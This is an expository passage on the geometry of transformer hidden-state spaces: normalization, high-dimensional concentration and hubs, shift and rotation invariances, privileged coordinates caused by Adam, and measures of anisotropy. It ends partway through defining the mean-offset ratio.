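# The geometry of transformer latent spaces and the question of a privileged central region

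## Latent spaces and the possible meanings of "centre"

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, each several thousand entries long in current models. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. The space containing these points is called "latent" because the coordinates are internal to the model. The coordinates acquire their meanings during training rather than from a designer.

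A large sample of text yields a large cloud of points. Whether this cloud has a centre that the model treats differently from other regions can't be answered without specifying the cloud, the type of centre and the type of difference. A model contains many such clouds, and one cloud can have several centres that lie far apart. The difference could be in a statistic, in the effect on the output or in the function the region serves.

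### From a token to a prediction

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". A tokenizer, a small program that runs before the model, splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps for Meta's Llama models, whose design has shaped many other open models. The model has a table with one vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it first looks up the vector for each token in the text. This vector is called the token embedding. It depends only on the token, so "is" starts with the same vector whatever the sentence is about.

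In Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, the vector has 4,096 coordinates. It passes through 32 layers of two blocks each. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block processes each position on its own. Neither kind of block replaces the vector. Each reads a normalized copy (one rescaled to a fixed length), computes an output of the same size and adds that output to what was there before:

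hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the vector that enters block i, and Fᵢ is the block's computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but carries each layer's results to later layers. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after a given layer.

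After the last block, the model normalizes the vector once more and uses the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, to score each token. It multiplies the vector and the token's row coordinate by coordinate, then adds up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If training went well, "Paris" has the highest probability.

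The token embeddings, the hidden states after each of the 32 layers, and the rows of the unembedding matrix form 34 clouds of points. Every point has 4,096 coordinates, but a position in one cloud need not mean the same thing in another, so the term "the latent space" can misleadingly suggest that there is only one. Elhage and colleagues warn against reading the unembedding matrix as the inverse of the embedding table. In a model without any layers, the two together would have to predict the next token from the current one, so they would map "Barack" to "Obama" rather than back to "Barack". The researchers also analysed the main directions of variation in both tables and found that the tables share some directions, while only one table uses others.

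Layers also differ from one another. The logit lens, a common technique for inspecting models, multiplies intermediate hidden states by the unembedding matrix as if they were final-layer states, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, this assumption fails badly enough that the lens gives uninterpretable readings in earlier layers.

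A model has a fixed, finite set of token embeddings, but every position in every possible text has its own hidden state. The mean hidden state therefore depends on the model, the layer and the sample of text, and there is no reason to expect Python code and novels to give the same mean.

### Measuring a cloud of points

The discussion below relies mainly on a few quantities. Length and distance are the ones taught in school, and a case study from Stan, a project that develops statistical software, derives them by extending Pythagoras's theorem from two coordinates to any number d.

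| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Length | ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²) | How far x lies from the origin, the point whose coordinates are all zero |
| Distance | ‖x − y‖ | The length of the difference between two vectors |
| Dot product | x·y = x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d | The sum of the products of matching coordinates |
| Cosine | x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | Agreement in direction: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions |
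| Mean vector | μ = (x⁽¹⁾ + … + x⁽ⁿ⁾) / n | The average of n vectors, coordinate by coordinate |
| Covariance | C_jk = average of (x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k) | How coordinates j and k vary together; where j = k, the variance of one coordinate |

Adding up the variances of all the coordinates gives the total variance V, a single number for how widely the cloud spreads. For any fixed point p,

average of ‖x − p‖² = V + ‖p − μ‖².

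When p is the origin, the average squared length is V + ‖μ‖². A cloud can therefore lie far from the origin because it is wide or because its mean is far from the origin, and lengths alone do not determine which. The formula also implies that the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data. The average squared distance between two points drawn at random from the cloud is 2V.

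Lengths, distances and cosines have an advantage over single coordinates because they stay the same when the residual stream is rotated. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Every coordinate would have a new value, but the origin would stay where it was.

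### Five candidates for a centre

Suppose a model's hidden states at some layer fall into two clusters, a tight one from code and a loose one from prose, and the sample contains twice as much prose as code. Where is the centre?

The origin is one candidate for the centre. It is the zero vector, so locating it requires no data. It matters to the arithmetic because lengths, cosines and the rescaling in normalization are all defined relative to it. However, hidden states need not lie near the origin, and in the example it could be well outside both clusters.

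The average lies a third of the way along the line from the middle of the prose cluster to the middle of the code cluster. It is a good summary of the sample, but there may be no text whose representation falls at that point. If the researcher had collected more code, the average would be closer to the code cluster.

"Centre" can also mean the region with the most points per unit of volume. Here that is probably somewhere inside the code cluster, because the cluster is tight, even though most of the data are prose. Another possible meaning is the hidden state that appears most often among the close neighbours of the others. This is likely to come from a piece of prose and lie near the middle of its own cluster. This kind of centre must be one of the hidden states in the data, and it depends on how distance is measured.

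The remaining candidate for the centre is a state the model returns to by default, such as the helpful manner a chatbot resumes after a user has asked it to play a pirate. A hidden state passes through each layer only once, so any return must happen over successive tokens or conversation turns. A researcher therefore has to run the model, push it away from its usual behaviour and see whether it returns, because a snapshot of the cloud can't show this. Such a default state could lie at the edge of the cloud.

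### What "privileged" can mean

A region or direction is statistically privileged if some measurement sets it apart from comparable ones. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tests single coordinates in this way. The rotation argument implies that no coordinate should be special. Whatever the model represents should then be spread across all of them, and the values in one hidden state should look like draws from a bell curve, whose kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) is 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values. After a random rotation of the same hidden states, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, which shows that the extreme values were aligned with particular coordinates.

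The researchers then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. These models performed essentially as well as the original, and their residual streams showed no sign of privileged coordinates. The special coordinates therefore seem to be a side effect of training that transformers don't need, even though the effect is large and consistent. The main suspected cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate.

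A direction is causally privileged if adding it to hidden states, or removing it from them, changes the output more than an equally large change along other directions does. The rotation experiments do not show whether the extreme coordinates are privileged in this sense. A model that developed them during training may depend on them heavily, even though a differently trained model works without them.

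Functional privilege means having a particular role. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the word mainly in this sense, for a small set of internal representations that a model can report on and reason with. When the researchers suppressed that set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. A claim of this type needs causal evidence that an intervention damages the function in question and spares others, because a big enough push in almost any direction will wreck a model's output.

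### A Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions

Everyday intuitions about centres come from three dimensions, where the middle of a swarm of bees has bees in it. In higher dimensions these intuitions fail even for a simple artificial cloud of points. In a standard Gaussian cloud, every coordinate of every point is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The centre of the cloud is the origin, which is both the mean and the point of highest density. In three dimensions, the points' distance from the centre averages about 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so many points lie close to it.

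In 4,096 dimensions, the squared length of a point is a sum of 4,096 independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 4,096 and variance 8,192. The length is therefore close to √4,096 = 64. The squared length has a standard deviation of about 90.5, and taking the square root divides this by roughly 2 × 64, so the length has a standard deviation of about 0.7. *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) proves that the average length in d dimensions differs from √d by at most 1/√d, which here is less than 0.016. The radius of the cloud is about forty times what it was in three dimensions, but its spread has hardly changed, so nearly all the points lie in a shell that is thin relative to its radius.

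The same reasoning gives the distance between two random points. Each coordinate of their difference has variance 2, so the squared distance averages 8,192 and the distance is about 90.5, with a spread of about 1. In Wegner's simulation of 100 points in 10,000 dimensions, the average distance was 141.50, against a predicted 141.42. The dot product of two random points has mean 0 and standard deviation 64. Dividing by the two lengths gives cosines with a spread of 64/4,096, or about 0.016, so the directions of most pairs of points are within one degree of a right angle. As the number of dimensions increases, the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their average, an effect mathematicians call concentration of distances.

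The centre is therefore closer to every point (64) than the points are to one another (90.5). The ratio of √2 occurs in any cloud of points, because squared distances to the mean average V and squared distances between points average 2V. In high dimensions, the relation holds for practically every point, not just on average. A researcher who finds that hidden states lie closer to their mean than to each other has therefore not yet learned anything about the model.

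The region around the centre is also effectively empty, even though the density is highest there, because it has so little volume. The density of the cloud is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher at a distance of 32 from the centre than at 64. But halving the radius of a ball in 4,096 dimensions divides its volume by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³. The drop in volume far outweighs the rise in density, so the chance that a random point falls within 32 of the centre is below one in 10⁵⁶⁵.

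Stan's case study makes the same point with a biased coin that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 successes in a row. It is about 10¹² times as probable as any particular sequence with 80 successes, but there are some 10²⁰ such sequences. In a million simulated runs, the highest number of successes was 96. Because the most probable outcome differs from the typical one, the densest region is a poor guide to where a model's hidden states will be.

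Unlike points in a standard Gaussian cloud, real hidden states cluster, can have a mean away from the origin, and vary much more along some directions than others (the anisotropy that most of the literature on these spaces discusses). If a cloud varied equally along only 50 directions, the spread of its lengths would be about 10 percent of their average, compared with 1 percent in the example, and the spread of its cosines would be about 0.14. The Gaussian figures are useful as a null model, which indicates the effects of dimension alone.

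### Hubs

When all distances are nearly equal, small differences decide which points count as neighbours. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies the effect by counting, for each point x, the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours, written N_k(x). Every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so N_k must average k, but how evenly the counts are spread can vary. The paper measures this by skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points, called hubs, have very high counts. For 10,000 Gaussian points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

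Hubs, the points that appear among the nearest neighbours of many other points, tend to be slightly nearer the mean. The correlation between how often a point appears as a neighbour and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

The cloud of 4,096 dimensions shows why. A typical point lies 64 from the centre, and a point two standard deviations further in lies at about 62.6. The typical point is on average 90.5 away from the rest of the cloud, and the inner point 89.5. The distances from any given point to the others have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so this difference of 1 is more than a full standard deviation. A point's nearest neighbours come from the extreme lower tail of its distances, where a shift of that size makes the inner point many times more likely to be among them. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, beyond some number of dimensions,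 the difference between two such points' average distances keeps growing as dimensions are added. Hubness is thus a property of the distribution and would not go away with a larger or cleaner sample.

A hub lies close to a great many points but in a sparsely populated part of the space, because so few points lie that near the centre. It is therefore an outlier under the usual statistical definition of an outlier as a point in an improbable place.

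Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 real data sets and found that hubs usually lie close to the mean of their own cluster, which often matters more than the overall mean. In one set of 2,000 handwritten digits, with 216 coordinates each, the correlation between a point's count and its distance was −0.11 for the overall mean and −0.69 for the nearest cluster mean. The same data set shows that the number of coordinates does not drive the effect. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally, was only about 8, and the skewness of the counts was a mild 0.8. Shuffling the values within each coordinate destroyed the dependence between coordinates and raised the skewness to 5.5.

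One exception is a standard Gaussian cloud, which has no hubs under cosine distance, the usual measure for language models. Cosine distance ignores length, and no direction in the cloud is more central than any other. This may not hold for hidden states. If their mean is far from the origin, their directions cluster around a common one, and some vectors will again be closer to the middle than others.

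### Hubs in next-token prediction

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, asked whether any of this affects language models in practice. To predict a token, a model compares a hidden state with the rows of the unembedding matrix, using the dot product and softmax, rather than computing Euclidean distances between hidden states. The researchers turned this comparison into a distance, 1 − p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to token y after context x. The most likely next tokens are then the context's nearest neighbours.

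They prove that this "probability distance" does not concentrate. The probabilities of all v tokens in the vocabulary sum to one, so the average distance from a context to a token is 1 − 1/v, whatever the dimension of the space. The variance of the distances is the average squared gap between a token's probability and 1/v. It is zero only if the model gives every token the same probability, which a trained model does not do. The spread relative to the average therefore does not shrink to zero as dimensions increase. This result concerns the limit of many dimensions and does not mean that the distances are evenly distributed. Because tens of thousands of tokens share a total probability of one, nearly all of them must be close to distance 1 from any context, while a few are much nearer.

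The experiments covered five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each (OPT, Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral) and used 50,000 contexts of 20 words from each of three text collections. A token counted as a hub if it was among the ten most likely continuations of at least 100 contexts. Every combination of model and collection had around 500 hubs and a skewness above 40. Each model's biggest hub was among the ten most likely continuations of between 11,715 and 19,255 of the 50,000 contexts.

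The reason seems to be token frequency, since distance concentration is ruled out and the hubs are common tokens such as line breaks, commas, "the", "and" and "in". A few tokens make up a large share of any ordinary text, so a model that always keeps them on its shortlist will often be right. Across all models and collections, the correlation between how often a hub was on the shortlist and how often the token occurs in that collection was at least 0.63. The hubs also shift with the kind of text. For Pythia on Pile10k, a mixed collection, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies from Pile10k itself and only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books. The hubs do no harm, as Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was correct 39 percent of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28 percent for other tokens.

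How the hubs form is less clear. Early checkpoints of Pythia already had hubs, but their link with frequency was weak at first and grew stronger during training. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the architecture may have a built-in bias towards hubs that the model then learns to use, but they have no causal account.

Euclidean distance gives different results on the same models. When contexts were compared, the hubs were neighbours of passages with which they had nothing in common. When rows of the unembedding matrix were compared, the hubs were mostly junk, such as OPT's padding token, runs of spaces in Pythia, and fragments of code punctuation in Llama. One row of Llama's matrix was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others, more than half the vocabulary. Token frequency did not predict which rows became hubs. The token "nearest to most others" in Llama is therefore a line break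 or "the" under the distance the model uses for prediction, but a fragment of punctuation under Euclidean distance, which an analyst would probably try first.

Nielsen and colleagues advise correcting for hubs before interpreting Euclidean neighbours. They also found that concentration of distances does not explain hubs in every case. In Llama, Mistral and OLMo, the distances between unembedding rows range down to zero, unlike concentrated distances, yet Euclidean hubs still appear for reasons that remain unknown.

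## What normalization and softmax do to distance and the origin

How much the origin matters in a model depends on normalization and softmax. Both discard some information about where a point lies. If every such step removes a difference between two regions, that difference can't affect what the model does, even if it is obvious in a plot.

### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Llama models use RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization. For a hidden state h with d coordinates,

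RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain γ is a learned vector, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Without the gain and ε, the result is √d · h/‖h‖, a vector that points the same way as h and always has length √d. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that length is 64.

GPT-2 and Pythia use the older LayerNorm, which has an extra step:

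LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m**1**) / √(s² + ε) + β

Here m and s² are the mean and variance of the coordinates of h, **1** is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and β is a learned bias. The number m is computed from h alone and is unrelated to the mean vector of a cloud. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that m**1** is the component of h along the all-ones direction. LayerNorm therefore removes that component and rescales the rest to length √d.

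The vector h = (2, 2, −1) has length 3. RMSNorm multiplies h by √3/3, or about 0.58. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which is 1, to get (1, 1, −2). The variance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, so LayerNorm then divides by the standard deviation, √2. The table leaves out gains, biases and ε.

| Input | After RMSNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, −1) | (1.15, 1.15, −0.58) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) |
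| (4, 4, −2), twice the first vector | (1.15, 1.15, −0.58) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) |
| (12, 12, 9), the first vector plus 10 in each coordinate | (1.08, 1.08, 0.81) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) |

Doubling the input vector doesn't change the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Adding 10 to every coordinate changes RMSNorm's output but not LayerNorm's, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) points out. In three dimensions, RMSNorm's outputs cover a sphere of radius √3, while LayerNorm's cover only the circle where that sphere meets the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero.

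The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and LayerNorm's bias moves it. Neither can restore the lengths and coordinate averages that the earlier steps removed, because those differ from vector to vector, while a layer applies the same gain and bias to every vector. The gain also has a sizeable effect on direction. In Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found an average angle of about 20 degrees between a hidden state and its normalized copy before attention blocks, and about 25 degrees before feed-forward blocks. The model uses RMSNorm, which would not turn the vector without a gain, so the gain accounts for the whole angle.

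LayerNorm seems to lose little of importance by removing the all-ones component. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between hidden states and the all-ones vector. In six of the models the angle averaged between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, which is roughly what an arbitrary direction would give in a space with this many dimensions. In GPT-2 XL it averaged 101.5 degrees, and the component makes up about 4 percent of the squared length. The two Llama models are more informative because their RMSNorm would have allowed information to be stored along the all-ones direction, yet their hidden states had almost no component there.

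### Why length still matters

Since normalization divides out the length, each block works from the hidden state's direction from the origin. The origin itself has no direction. The formula would give 0/0 there without the constant ε, and gives zero with it. Two hidden states that are very close together but on opposite sides of the origin can be normalized to opposite ends of the sphere, 128 apart in a model with 4,096 coordinates. The constant ε smooths this jump only very near the origin. At a common value of 10⁻⁵, it dominates the denominator within a radius of about 0.2, whereas hidden states in Llama 3 8B had an average length of 12.1 in Gupta and colleagues' data.

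The origin is thus special because the input to the next block breaks down there, but this gives no reason to expect hidden states to gather there. In a LayerNorm model, the input also breaks down at every other multiple of the all-ones vector, so the special points form a line through the origin.

Length has an effect when a block adds its output to the stream. If the update u is perpendicular to h, it turns the hidden state by an angle θ with

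tan θ = ‖u‖ / ‖h‖.

Suppose the hidden state h is (2, 2, −1) and a block adds the update u = (2, −1, 2). The two vectors are perpendicular and both have length 3, so the update turns h by 45 degrees. If h had been (20, 20, −10), which is identical after normalization, the same update would have turned it by only 5.7 degrees. An update shorter than h can turn it by at most the angle whose sine is ‖u‖/‖h‖. Two hidden states with the same direction therefore give the next block the same input but can end up far apart in direction after its update.

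McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, say that a hidden state's length has little effect when a model runs but matters during training, because the gradient that passes back through normalization shrinks in proportion to 1/‖h‖. They tested this by setting large coordinates to zero one at a time, and the gradient's size multiplied by the root mean square of the hidden state stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95.

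In standard models, hidden states can grow longer as blocks add to them, which gives later blocks less influence on their direction. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, trained small GPT-style models that prevent this growth. Their method removes the part of each update u that is parallel to the hidden state h, then rotates h by an angle that depends on ‖u‖/‖h‖, keeping its length fixed. With 24 and 36 layers, these models reached a lower loss than ordinary ones, so transformers evidently don't need a hidden state's distance from the origin to vary with depth.

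### Shifting the unembedding matrix

Softmax removes a different kind of information. Let x be the normalized final hidden state and w_y the row of the unembedding matrix for token y, so that the token's score is w_y·x. Now add the same vector c to every row. The score becomes

(w_y + c)·x = w_y·x + c·x.

The extra term c·x depends on the context but is the same for every token. In the softmax formula it becomes a factor e^(c·x) in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. If "Paris" scores 5 and "Lyon" scores 2, then "Paris" is about 20 times (e³) as likely. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that ratio.

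One can therefore move the centroid of these rows anywhere, including to the origin, without changing any prediction. The shift does change the rows' lengths and the angles between them. Adding a long enough c makes all the rows point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine close to 1, and subtracting the centroid usually brings the average close to 0. A high average cosine among the rows is therefore not, on its own, evidence about how the model predicts. The shift doesn't change the differences between rows, so the Euclidean hubs among Llama's unembedding rows would remain.

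Hidden states cannot be shifted in the same way. Adding c to all of them changes their directions, and by a different amount for each. A linear layer that read them directly could compensate by changing its bias, since W(h + c) + (b − Wc) = Wh + b. But in these models normalization comes between the residual stream and every matrix that reads it, and RMSNorm has no parameter that would subtract c before dividing by the length. The architecture therefore fixes the origin of the hidden states. (LayerNorm cancels shifts along the all-ones direction, as the table shows, but no others.) The distance of the mean hidden state from the origin, relative to the spread of the cloud, is thus a property of the model, while the corresponding figure for the centroid of the unembedding rows depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights is used.

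This assumes that the unembedding matrix is separate from the token embedding matrix. Some models, including Google's Gemma, tie the two by using one matrix for both. Adding c to every row of a tied matrix still has no effect on the softmax, but it also adds c to every hidden state at the start of the residual stream, which changes the result of the first normalization. Tying therefore removes the freedom to shift the rows, so the centroid has a definite position relative to the origin.

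GPT-2 is an exception despite its tied matrix. It adds a learned position vector to each token embedding before the first layer, so adding c to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves the hidden states unchanged. The output scores all change by the same amount, which softmax cancels. Llama and Gemma encode position inside the attention blocks instead, so they have no position vectors that could offset the shift.

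### Rotations and favoured coordinates

Rotations preserve all lengths, so they pass through RMSNorm intact. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the full recipe. Choose a rotation Q, whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Apply Q to the token embeddings and to the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ. Each hidden state h becomes Qh. Leaving out the gain, RMSNorm(Qh) = Q RMSNorm(h), so a reading matrix computes

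WQᵀ · Q RMSNorm(h) = W RMSNorm(h),

exactly as before. Multiplying the token embeddings and all the writing matrices by one positive number also has no effect, apart from the influence of ε.

The gain γ complicates the recipe because it scales each coordinate separately, so applying it before a rotation gives a different result from applying it afterwards. Multiplying γ into the next matrix beforehand solves this and leaves a plain RMSNorm. This fails in models that normalize a block's output just before adding it to the stream, because no matrix follows that could absorb the gain. LayerNorm needs a further conversion because it treats the all-ones direction differently from all others. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models, moves the subtraction of the coordinate average into neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm one. *QuaRot* (2024) uses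 the symmetry to rotate trained models and remove extreme coordinate values, which makes it easier to store the numbers in 4 bits each.

Trained models nevertheless have such extreme values in particular coordinates. In their 2023 experiments, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination. To test LayerNorm, an obvious candidate, they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that applies the same gain to every coordinate. It performed just as well, and its extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible, they randomly rotated a trained model, and its loss of about 3.02 barely changed.

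The researchers also trained models with built-in rotations. In one, all the layers computed in one set of coordinates while the residual stream used another. The stream looked normal, but the extreme values still appeared in the layers' coordinates. When every layer had a different rotation, the extreme values almost vanished there too. The effect apparently needs many layers working in the same coordinates. This fits the suspicion about Adam, whose adjustments depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, but the researchers did not consider the question settled.

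Caples and Neuhaus later tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The model was tiny, but McClendon and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which was trained on a trillion tokens with an optimizer other than Adam and lacks the usual outliers.

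The Adam optimizer causes some coordinates to stand out, but which ones do is largely a matter of chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed and looked at the three largest coordinates of the attention sink, a token that draws attention regardless of its meaning. The versions had none of these coordinates in common. No coordinate is special in the architecture, because reordering the coordinates along with their gains and weights leaves the model unchanged.

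### Distances that training does not fix

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) extend the argument beyond rotations in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They consider only the last step, where a context vector λ and a token vector γ (here a row of the unembedding matrix, not a gain) give the score λ·γ. For any invertible matrix A and any vector β, replacing every γ with Aγ + β and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose, leaves every probability unchanged. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, and softmax cancels the term from β because it is the same for every token.

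Suppose two tokens have the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we multiply the first coordinate of every token vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by 10, the scores do not change, but the two token vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. The training objective depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it has the same value for both sets of vectors. Euclidean distances and angles between token vectors therefore have no guaranteed meaning.

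Park and colleagues propose a replacement based on concepts that can vary independently. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French. The researchers require the directions for two such concepts to be at right angles, and they call any inner product (a generalized dot product) with this property a causal inner product. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on the other. This leads them to

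⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. In effect, the formula rescales the cloud of token vectors until it varies equally in all directions and then takes an ordinary dot product. It gives the same value after any change of the kind described above: u becomes Au, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the A's cancel. Subtracting the mean is part of computing a covariance, so the arbitrary centroid drops out as well. The formula is not the only one that meets the requirement, however. The derivation leaves d numbers free, and the researchers set them all to 1 for lack of a principle to choose them by.

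Under this inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in Llama 2 7B were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mainly pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms. The researchers also used the inner product to turn the male-to-female direction into a vector they could add to the context. For the text "Long live the", adding a small multiple of this vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". Ordinary dot products did surprisingly well on Llama 2 but failed to capture meaning in Gemma 2B. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tied embeddings might be responsible, since they make the origin meaningful, but did not test this.

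The near-right angles are weaker evidence than they appear, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. The intervention on "king" and "queen" is better evidence because its result depends on what the model does.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why ordinary distances partly work. It analyses a simplified model of next-token prediction and argues that gradient descent tends to reach solutions in which unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular, although other solutions would also satisfy the objective. As with Adam and the special coordinates, training selects one of many equivalent descriptions.

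The argument of Park and colleagues covers only the final step, and the rest of the architecture allows fewer changes of coordinates. RMSNorm places hidden states on a sphere, which uneven stretching would distort, so Euclidean length matters in the residual stream. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about what a model computes must hold under every change of coordinates that the architecture can absorb, and these changes depend on the part of the model. Attention compares queries with keys by dot product, and in the basic design, transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the dot products unchanged. Angles between keys are therefore as arbitrary as angles between token vectors.

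### Which statements about a centre survive

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The list below sorts statements about a centre in the same way. For hidden states in an RMSNorm model, the architecture permits rotations and a common rescaling. "Stretching" means any other invertible linear change, such as multiplying one coordinate by 10.

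- "The mean lies a third of the way from the prose cluster to the code cluster" survives rotation, rescaling, shifting and stretching. So does "the densest region is inside the code cluster", because stretching multiplies the density everywhere by the same factor.
- "The mean hidden state is not at the origin" survives everything except a shift, which RMSNorm rules out. In a LayerNorm model, one has to remove the all-ones component before checking.
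- "The average cosine between hidden states is 0.6" and "this hidden state is the nearest to the mean" survive rotation and common rescaling. Stretching can make either one false.
- "The mean is 40 units from the origin" survives rotation only. It needs a comparison, such as the typical length of a hidden state.
- "The mean lies mostly along one coordinate" does not survive rotation. It describes one set of trained weights.
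- "The unembedding rows lie far from the origin" does not survive a shift, so it says nothing about the predictions of an untied model. "This token is the closest to the centroid of the rows" survives shifting, and also stretching if one measures distance with the inverse covariance.
- "Pushing hidden states towards the mean changes the output more than an equally long push in another direction" survives rotation and common rescaling. Stretching would alter which pushes are equally long.
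- "The chatbot goes back to its helpful manner after a few turns" survives any change that preserves the outputs, because it doesn't refer to coordinates.

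## How anisotropy is measured

In research on language models, anisotropy can mean that hidden states point in similar directions from the origin, or that they vary much more along some axes than along others. The first property depends on where the cloud of hidden states lies relative to the origin and the second on the cloud's shape, so a cloud can have either without the other. Some published disagreements about anisotropy come from measures that mix the two.

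### Average cosine

Researchers most often measure anisotropy by averaging the cosine of the angle between randomly drawn pairs of hidden states. They usually read an average of 0 as perfect isotropy and one near 1 as extreme anisotropy.

A short calculation gives a more exact interpretation. Divide each of n vectors by its length to get unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ, and let ū be their average. The squared length of ū is its dot product with itself, which expands into n² terms:

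‖ū‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ

The n terms with i = j equal 1. The other n(n − 1) terms are cosines between different vectors. If A is the average of those cosines, then

‖ū‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) A.

For 10,000 vectors, the average cosine A differs from ‖ū‖², the squared length of the average unit vector, by at most about 0.0001. A therefore measures how strongly the vectors' directions favor one side of the origin, and it depends very little on how they spread around their average direction.

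Points in a standard Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions lie about 64 from its centre. If the cloud's centre moves from the origin to a point 192 away, two of its points have a dot product of about 192² = 36,864, and each has a squared length of about 36,864 + 4,096 = 40,960. The average cosine is then about 36,864/40,960 = 0.9, even though the cloud still varies equally in every direction.

If the cloud instead stays centred on the origin and is stretched along one axis until the standard deviation there is 192 rather than 1, the average squared length is again about 40,960, with 90 percent of it along that axis. But every point has an equally likely counterpart on the opposite side of the origin, so the unit vectors average to zero and the average cosine is 0. By the usual reading of average cosine, this stretched cloud is perfectly isotropic, while the round, off-centre cloud is highly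 anisotropic.

Whether a cosine counts as high depends on the dimension, so *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares models with isotropic Gaussian clouds. In such a cloud, the cosine that 5 percent of pairs exceed is 0.41 in 16 dimensions and 0.026 in 4,096. An average cosine of 0.1 in a large model is therefore a clear offset from zero.

### The mean-offset ratio

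A more direct measure of the offset is the length of the mean vector μ divided by the root-mean-square length of the vectors:

R = ‖μ‖ / √(average of ‖x‖²)

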